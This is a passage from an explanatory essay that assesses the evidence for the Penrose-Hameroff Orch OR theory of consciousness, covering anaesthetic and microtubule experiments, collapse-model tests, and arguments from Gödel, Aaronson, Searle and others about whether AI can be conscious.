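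The largest difference was over distance. Tegmark considered alternatives 24 nanometres apart, about the width of the whole tube, whereas in Orch OR nuclei move by femtometres. The closer together two alternatives are, the less they differ in their effect on the surroundings, and the longer the superposition lasts. The reply also assumed that water and protein screen electric forces more strongly, and it treated tubulin as a dipole rather than a bare charge. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, adds that Tegmark assumed thermal equilibrium, which a living thing reaches only when it dies. A cell constantly burns fuel, and some models suggest that a steady supply of energy can keep dipoles oscillating together, even in warm conditions. Wiest acknowledges that a later analysis of that kind found the brain too cold for this, though it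 modelled simple chains rather than tubes.

The reply was right that Tegmark had not tested the theory as Penrose and Hameroff stated it. But even 10⁻⁴ seconds is 250 times too short for a 25-millisecond moment. The assumed small separations protect each tubulin from decoherence but also reduce E_G, which is why the theory needs so many tubulins. A time of 10⁻⁴ seconds would be more than long enough for the faster version if it held for 10¹⁵ entangled tubulins in many different cells, but nobody has shown that it does.

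Measurements have begun to supplement the calculations. Ma and Wang report an experiment in which an excited quantum state in microtubules lasted about 10⁻⁸ seconds, a tenth of what the faster version of the theory needs. The state also involved electrons that had absorbed light, not the superposition of displaced mass that the theory requires. Hameroff and Penrose have pointed to photosynthesis as proof that warm, wet biology can use quantum coherence. Echternach notes that researchers now attribute part of that evidence to molecular vibrations coupled to the electrons. Still, Kuhn says he has gone from "extremely skeptical" of the theory to sceptical, partly because of discoveries in quantum biology.

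### Do anaesthetics act on microtubules?

Hameroff thinks anaesthetics work by acting on microtubules, an idea that addresses a real puzzle. The strength of an anaesthetic gas closely follows how well it dissolves in olive oil, even across chemically very different gases. Half a dose of one gas and half a dose of another also add up to roughly one full dose. Wiest argues that this pattern points to a single main target, and that no known combination of ion channels, the targets usually proposed, explains it. He accepts that other targets contribute, since mice without working receptors for the brain chemical GABA partly resist the gas isoflurane.

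If anaesthetics act on microtubules, a drug that binds to microtubules should change how an anaesthetic works. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from Wiest's laboratory, tested this with epothilone B, which stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain. The researchers repeatedly exposed eight male rats to 4% isoflurane and timed how long each took to lose the reflex of turning back onto its feet. The people doing the timing didn't know when the rats had received the drug. After the injection, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex (p = 0.0016), and seven of the eight showed a delay.

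All the drug sessions came after the undrugged ones, however, so the rats might have slowed because they were getting used to isoflurane. Four other rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds between their early and late sessions, although over a longer series. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could account for about 40 of the 69 seconds in the main group, which they considered too little to explain the result. But when they removed eight outlying measurements, the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown was only 13 to 43 seconds, and tolerance of 40 seconds would cover nearly all of that range. Their tolerance estimate was also very uncertain. A group of rats given dummy injections on the same schedule would have been a better test of tolerance.

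The follow-up in mice did not reproduce the result. Li, You and colleagues (2025), in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, gave groups of 11 or 12 male mice repeated doses for two to five weeks and measured the concentration of isoflurane at which half of them lost the reflex:

| Drug | Effect on microtubules | With drug | With saline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | stabilises | 0.75% | 0.97% |
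| Paclitaxel | stabilises | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Vinblastine | destabilises | 0.74% | 0.98% |

Epothilone D, a close relative of the drug used in the rat study, made the mice easier to anaesthetise, the opposite of the effect expected from the rat study. Vinblastine had almost the same effect, although it destabilises microtubules and epothilone D stabilises them. Paclitaxel had a small effect in the expected direction, but little of it enters the brain. Wiest nevertheless writes in *Conscious active inference II* that the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" an interaction between microtubule drugs and isoflurane, and Ma and Wang call it a broad replication. The mouse study supports some kind of interaction but not the specific prediction that stabilising microtubules delays unconsciousness, although the two studies differed in species, drug and length of treatment.

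Both experiments test the link between microtubules and anaesthesia, but not whether quantum effects are involved. Neurons use microtubules as tracks for moving supplies to their synapses, so a drug that acts on them could alter an animal's response to anaesthesia in a classical way. Wiest thinks this unlikely because isoflurane's known effects on synapses don't seem to involve microtubules. That leaves the classical explanation without direct support, but these experiments provide no more support for the quantum one.

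### Ultraviolet light in microtubules

In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (2024), Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues looked for a collective quantum effect in the microtubules themselves. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it as fluorescence. In superradiance, many molecules share one excitation and emit light together, much faster than any of them would alone. They calculated that networks of more than 100,000 tryptophans should have strongly superradiant states, even near body temperature. If so, larger structures should re-emit a larger share of the light they absorb.

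They checked this with purified protein from pig brains. Separate tubulins re-emitted 10.6% of the light that their tryptophans absorbed, and assembled microtubules re-emitted 15.7% to 19.5%. The second figure is a range because microtubules scatter light, which makes their absorption hard to measure. The increase fits the prediction, but the superradiant states appear only in the calculations. Wiest calls the result direct evidence of superradiance, whereas Echternach, who also favours further work on the theory, leaves open whether the fluorescence proves it.

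The experiment makes it more plausible that tubulins in a warm microtubule can act together in a quantum way. But the brightest states last only hundreds of femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) and require ultraviolet light. Orch OR needs superpositions of mass that last far longer and occur inside living neurons.

Hameroff has said that failing to find quantum effects in microtubules, or finding that anaesthetics do not dampen them, would count against the theory. He and Penrose used a $230,000 grant to bring together laboratories to test both. In one experiment, tubulin took hundreds of milliseconds to re-emit half of the light it had trapped, and microtubules took more than a second. By Hameroff's account, two anaesthetics shortened the delay, but a good control, a chemically related drug that is not an anaesthetic, did not. All fluorescence is quantum in a broad sense, however,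 so passing the first test is little evidence for the theory's claims about gravity and collapse. Hameroff proposes to test whether the effects of many anaesthetics on microtubules match their strength in patients. Ma and Wang say that only computer models have so far shown such a match.

### The search for radiation from collapse

Objective reduction is a claim about all matter, so physicists can test it without studying brains. In most theories of spontaneous collapse, a particle is jolted when it collapses to one place, and a charged particle gives off radiation when jolted. In 2021 a team that included Diósi reported an underground search for this radiation. The results ruled out the simplest form of Diósi's model, in which the only length that matters is the size of an atomic nucleus.

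Smearing each particle's mass over a larger distance can rescue the model, but it makes collapse slower. In 2022 Diósi and several colleagues calculated that, to keep Orch OR's conscious moment at 25 milliseconds with nuclei displaced by their own width, the brain would need 4 × 10²³ tubulins in superposition. These would take up 4 × 10¹⁷ neurons, and the brain has about 10¹¹. Physics World reported that the team thought a more sophisticated collapse model, perhaps one that conserves energy, might make the theory more plausible.

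McQueen accepts the calculation but points out that Penrose and Hameroff never held the version it refutes. Penrose and Diósi agree on how long a superposition lasts but disagree about how it collapses. In Diósi's model, collapse is gradual. In Penrose's version, it is instant and works backwards in time, so the particle turns out to have been in one place all along, and there is no jolt and no radiation. But Penrose has no exact mathematics for this, so his version makes fewer predictions, which is partly why the experiment doesn't rule it out.

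The formula for τ could still be tested more directly. Hameroff and Penrose suggest putting a ten-micrometre crystal cube in a superposition of two locations about the width of an atomic nucleus apart. In 2014 they thought this experiment was close to the limit of existing technology. If the formula is right, the superposition should collapse within seconds or minutes. If it lasted much longer, and the cube was properly isolated from its surroundings, this form of objective reduction would be wrong, and so would Orch OR.

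### The reviews of 2025 and 2026

Wiest's review is the most confident recent case for the theory. Besides the anaesthetic and optical results, he relies on a 2022 study by Christian Kerskens and David López-Pérez. They used an unusual MRI method and found a signal in awake people that followed the heartbeat, which they interpreted as a sign of entanglement in the brain. This would be the only direct evidence from living people. But Ma and Wang found no published independent replication, and a critic has suggested that ordinary pulsation and blood flow could produce such a signal.

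*Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* (Arias-Carrión, Ortega-Robles and Manjarrez, 2026), however, searched the literature from 1990 to 2025 and found no study that had shown entanglement, long-lived coherence or collapse in neural tissue by the standards physicists apply to quantum systems in the laboratory. Ma and Wang asked whether each quantum theory of consciousness is physically feasible, explains experience and makes testable predictions. They found that none convincingly met all three requirements, but rated the microtubule theories relatively well because laboratories can do experiments to test them.

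Much of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence for the theory. Wiest counts the several findings that now fit it, but the critics want findings that ordinary biology could not explain, and so far there are none. The critics' standard is better here, because a theory that adds new physics to the brain should explain something that the old physics can't. Even Sergi and colleagues, who want to develop Orch OR, say that entanglement between neurons has yet to be proven. In October 2026, Echternach proposed that researchers directly measure how long coherence lasts in an intact microtubule before they argue about what it might do.

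## The 2025 interviews and whether AI can be conscious

Kuhn had already begun to change his mind about quantum theories when he interviewed Penrose and Hameroff again in 2025. Kuhn (2024), in *A Landscape of Consciousness*, recalls that he had "utterly dismissed" such theories until he wrote his survey of the field, an article of about 175,000 words for a biophysics journal. At the end of the survey he disclosed, with some reluctance, his own hunch, a mixture of dualism (the view that the mind is non-physical) and idealism (the view that everything is ultimately mental). In a footnote he ranked some form of quantum consciousness second, which he says surprised him.

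After the 2025 interviews, Kuhn said he had moved from "extremely" sceptical to sceptical, in part because of quantum biology and his own long attention to consciousness. Neither reason has much to do with computers, so someone could share his new opinion of microtubules and still think Penrose is wrong about Gödel and AI.

### What Penrose and Hameroff said

Kuhn's essay on the six-part interview presents Penrose as an opponent of computational functionalism, which Kuhn describes as the prevailing view, especially among AI experts. But the remarks Kuhn quotes are about physics and microtubules, and none mentions AI. Closer To Truth's *Penrose-Hameroff’s Orchestrated Objective Reduction* collects some statements Penrose made earlier on the series. In one, he says that the missing physics between the quantum and classical worlds "is the only place where you could have non-computational activity".

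Penrose was more direct about algorithms in another interview that year, on the neuroscientist David Eagleman's podcast (Eagleman, 2025, *Is consciousness related to quantum physics?*). Eagleman asked whether humans have forms of insight that algorithms fundamentally cannot replicate, and Penrose agreed that they do. He also said that a computer could reproduce collapse if it were purely random. Present-day chatbots choose their words partly at random, but in Penrose's view this brings them no closer to understanding.

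Hameroff's 2025 interviews took place at the Barcelona conference, where Closer To Truth lists "AI and transhuman consciousness" among the topics. According to Summify's machine-written summary of his interview *Stuart Hameroff*, he allows that non-biological materials might host orchestrated quantum processes. He also suggests that plants may be conscious, since they contain microtubules and respond to anaesthetics. If these ideas are right, a plant might have some experience while a chatbot has none. The wording is the summariser's, not Hameroff's, but both ideas fit the theory.

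### Kuhn's survey and conscious machines

In his survey, Kuhn (2024) asks whether AI could become conscious if each family of theories were right. He answers yes for materialism and mostly no for dualism. He calls quantum theories "the lead category", and an updated version of the survey, Closer To Truth's *AI Consciousness*, describes conscious AI as "almost certain" if a quantum theory is true. The only obstacle he sees is the practical difficulty of controlling so many fragile quantum states.

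Kuhn's verdict covers all quantum theories together, but his reason for it doesn't fit Orch OR. He appeals to the great processing power of quantum systems and the many paths they can follow at once, but Penrose isn't looking for more processing power. If Orch OR is right, a machine won't be conscious, however much it computes, unless the computation ends in the right kind of collapse.

Kuhn's conclusion is better supported than his reason for it. Elsewhere in the survey he quotes a 2024 article in which Hameroff and two colleagues discuss moving a person's consciousness into an artificial medium. Hameroff thinks this could happen in "artificial nanotubes made of carbon fullerenes", as long as there is "enough mass superposition to reach threshold in a reasonable time". So one of the theory's two founders believes that people could build something conscious, though it wouldn't be a digital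 computer.

### Two arguments against conscious AI

Penrose and Hameroff's case contains two separate arguments about AI, and people often run them together. One starts from Gödel's theorem:

1. Human understanding is not computable.
2. AI systems only compute.
3. So AI systems do not understand.

The other starts from Orch OR:

1. Consciousness requires orchestrated collapses.
2. Digital chips have none.
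3. So nothing that runs on digital chips is conscious.

The argument from Gödel is independent of any claims about microtubules or gravity. Most logicians who have examined its first premise reject it or consider it unproven. The argument's conclusion is also only about understanding, unless one assumes that consciousness is unified.

The argument from Orch OR does not depend on whether Gödel's theorem applies to the mind. But even if experiments showed that collapses in microtubules make people conscious, a machine might be conscious for some other reason. The argument therefore needs the stronger claim that nothing else can produce consciousness.

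Its second premise also needs explaining, because Hameroff believes that collapses happen everywhere. On the series he has said that "proto-conscious, undifferentiated moments are ubiquitous in the universe". A chip would have these moments, as a rock does. But engineers design chips so that stray quantum events don't disturb the ones and zeros, and any collapses inside have no organised connection with the program. A chatbot's answers would then have nothing to do with consciousness.

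The arguments, along with computational functionalism, give different verdicts on different machines:

| Machine | Argument from Gödel | Argument from Orch OR | Computational functionalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI program on digital chips | Does not understand | Not conscious | Conscious if it runs the right computation |
| Full simulation of a brain on digital chips | Impossible, since the brain does something non-computable | Not conscious | Conscious |
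| Quantum computer | Does not understand | Not conscious unless its collapses are of the right kind | Conscious if it runs the right computation |
| Device built for orchestrated collapse | Not ruled out, if the collapses are non-computable | Conscious | Depends on what it computes |

The rough figures for microtubules suggest that the last device could be as small as a speck of soot. A conscious moment of 25 milliseconds needs a gravitational self-energy of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, and a carbon nucleus displaced by its own radius contributes around 10⁻⁴⁷ joules. The device would therefore need some 4 × 10¹⁴ carbon atoms, which weigh about eight billionths of a gram. The hard part would be keeping all those atoms in one shared superposition for 25 milliseconds and arranging for them to carry information.

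Hameroff said on the Diamond Mind podcast that he expects the right material to be organic. But the formula for the collapse time contains only mass and distance, so it doesn't favor carbon. His preference has to come from chemistry, such as the rings of electrons in organic molecules that he thinks carry the quantum states in tubulin. If engineers produced the same kind of collapse in another material, it's hard to see why the theory would rule out consciousness there.

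### Chess

The argument from Orch OR makes no prediction about how clever a digital computer can become, but Position C implies that people can do something that programs can't. Penrose takes his examples of this from chess and mathematics in the abstract of his 2019 Oxford lecture.

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a chess position in which Black is ahead by two rooks and a bishop, but White's pawns form a wall that Black's pieces cannot get through. White can draw by moving the king back and forth behind the wall. Deep Thought, the strongest chess computer of its day, played White and took a rook with one of the pawns, which opened the wall and left White in a hopeless position. Deep Thought could look only a limited number of moves ahead, and winning a rook looked good within that limit. A person sees that the wall will hold however long the game goes on, much as one sees that a search for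 an odd sum of two even numbers will never end.

In 2017 the Penrose Institute published a similar puzzle. White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and some pawns. The queen and rooks are stuck behind blocked pawns, and the bishops all move on dark squares, so White's king is safe on light ones. Chess engines wrongly scored the position as an easy win for Black. But an engine playing White can draw without the right score. It only has to find that the tempting captures lose, which a modern engine can do by searching ahead, and then move its king around as a person would. A game is also drawn after fifty moves on each side without a capture or a pawn move, so a deep enough search can correct the score.

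Chess is a poor place to look for non-computability because the game is finite, so a large enough computer could in principle solve it. Penrose's positions illustrate that humans and computers choose moves differently, but they don't show that humans can find moves a computer can't. The New York Review of Books' reviewer of *The Emperor's New Mind* asked who could be confident that a world champion would still beat the best program in ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, eight years after the book came out.

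John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, similarly objected in *Review of Penrose book for Bulletin AMS* (1990) that Penrose's arguments made no reference to 40 years of research in the field. Penrose did expect some progress from AI. In a 2018 keynote at a United Nations meeting, which the ITU transcribed, he called it "very likely" that AI would reach the level of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement mostly without our noticing.

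### Mathematics

Mathematics is a better test than chess because Penrose's central argument is about mathematics. Solving test problems is weak evidence because somebody already knows the answers, so proving a new theorem counts for more.

Each new theorem an AI system proves weakens the practical case for position C. If some human mathematics is beyond computers, signs of it should appear in research, where memorised methods run out and people have to rely on insight. A defender of Penrose could say that such systems learn from human proofs and so borrow human understanding. That is reasonable for routine problems, but less convincing for a conjecture that no human had managed to prove.

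Still, such theorems do not refute the claim that human understanding goes beyond computation in principle. A proof that a machine can check is a finite string of symbols that follows fixed rules. A program with no mathematical insight could find any proof that people can write in this form by trying every possible string in order of length, although this might take longer than the age of the universe. Penrose's claim is that no single sound procedure that we could know to be sound covers everything mathematicians could ever establish. A finite list of machine successes cannot count against that claim, and by the same reasoning a finite list of human successes cannot support it.

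Proving a theorem also doesn't show that a system experiences anything. Someone who holds position B expects that a program could write the same proof as a conscious mathematician without being conscious.

Penrose could reply that solving a problem is different from understanding it, and that when a machine finds a proof, only the people who read it understand it. But position C is true only if understanding affects what one can do. If machines can do all of a mathematician's work without understanding it, that is what position B describes.

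### Aaronson's reply to Penrose

Aaronson debated Penrose at a physics symposium in Minnesota in May 2016. Aaronson's notes for the talk, *Can computers become conscious?*, list five disagreements. In two of them, he sides with established science. He expects quantum mechanics to keep working without a new rule for collapse, and he is unwilling to go against neuroscientists on microtubules until the evidence changes.

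A third disagreement came up because Penrose surprised him by proposing to set Gödel aside and rely on the argument that natural selection could not have given us an algorithm for mathematics. Aaronson answered that biologists have often heard that something could not have evolved, and that such arguments have a poor record. He added that if mathematical ability really had no survival value, one would expect an obsession with it only in a tiny group of oddballs, and rested his case. (It got the biggest laugh of the talk.)

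Aaronson said that he can't directly see which formal systems are consistent. He would bet his left leg that Peano arithmetic is, and standard set theory seems fine to him, but if one very strong axiom is added to it, he answers "Beats me". He forms these opinions by trial and error, and nothing in Gödel's theorem prevents a program from doing the same. If Penrose replies that the program doesn't *really* see that the axioms are consistent, Aaronson asks why Penrose needs axioms at all, since he could make the same point about the taste of a strawberry.

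Aaronson's remaining objection most weakens the link between non-computability and consciousness. He sees no good reason to think that any physical process can solve uncomputable problems. But even if the brain could, he asks whether giving it "a big hardware upgrade" makes consciousness any less mysterious. A box that correctly determines whether any program will ever halt would do something no computer can, yet it seems just as "robotic" to him as an ordinary computer. Penrose argues that conscious understanding must be non-computable, which does not imply that non-computable things are conscious, so he isn't committed to calling the box conscious. But then non-computability alone cannot explain why the brain is conscious, and something else in Orch OR must explain it.

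Aaronson thinks functionalists face problems too. He asks whether, if the right computation is enough for consciousness, an AI would be conscious while running in encrypted form with the only key in another galaxy, or whether running its code three times to catch errors would create three minds. He suspects that it may matter whether anyone can copy a mind. People can copy a program exactly, but nobody knows how to do that with a brain, and if the relevant details are quantum, physics may forbid it. This is a possible difference between brains and computers that doesn't require non-computable physics.

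### Would a simulated brain be conscious?

Many functionalists reason from a thought experiment in which surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with silicon chips. Each chip responds to signals exactly as the old neuron did, so you go on behaving as before. At the end your brain is all silicon, and it is hard to say when your consciousness could have stopped. According to Closer To Truth's *Virtual Immortality*, David Chalmers thinks your experience would not change at all, whereas the philosopher John Searle imagined it shrinking while your behaviour stayed the same.

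Penrose can object that if a neuron does something non-computable that affects its signals, no digital chip can do its job in every situation. Hameroff could say something similar about a chip with no collapses inside it. To them, the thought experiment assumes what is in dispute. But if surgeons could one day replace a mathematician's neurons with digital chips, and she went on proving new theorems as well as before, it would be very hard to keep believing in position C.

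Searle denied that programs are conscious without relying on any of this. On the series he compared a simulated brain to a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't get anybody wet. But he thought a machine with the brain's power to cause consciousness would really be conscious, whatever its material, just as an artificial heart really pumps blood. A functionalist will reply that simulating some things does reproduce them, since a simulated calculator really adds. The disagreement is then about whether consciousness is more like rain or addition, and Gödel's theorem doesn't help answer that.

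Others have reached Searle's conclusion for different reasons. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told *Closer To Truth* in 2012 that he was a functionalist, but in a 2024 book he writes that "Intelligence is computable, but consciousness is not". He now thinks digital computers could in principle do everything people do and never be conscious, because of the way their hardware is connected. Kossowska (2026), in *Prof. Anil Seth TED Talk*, reports a talk in which the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that conscious AI is very unlikely. In a passage that *Closer To Truth* quotes, Seth ties consciousness to "our nature as living organisms". Neither Koch nor Seth claims that machines will fail at mathematics, so a machine that excels at it doesn't contradict either of them.

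Aaronson is less impressed with Searle than with Penrose. He complains that saying brains are conscious because of their causal powers is like saying a sleeping pill works because of its power to make people sleepy. He thinks anyone who denies that computers can be conscious should explain the physical difference between a brain and a computer, and he admires Penrose as almost the only sceptic who has tried to.
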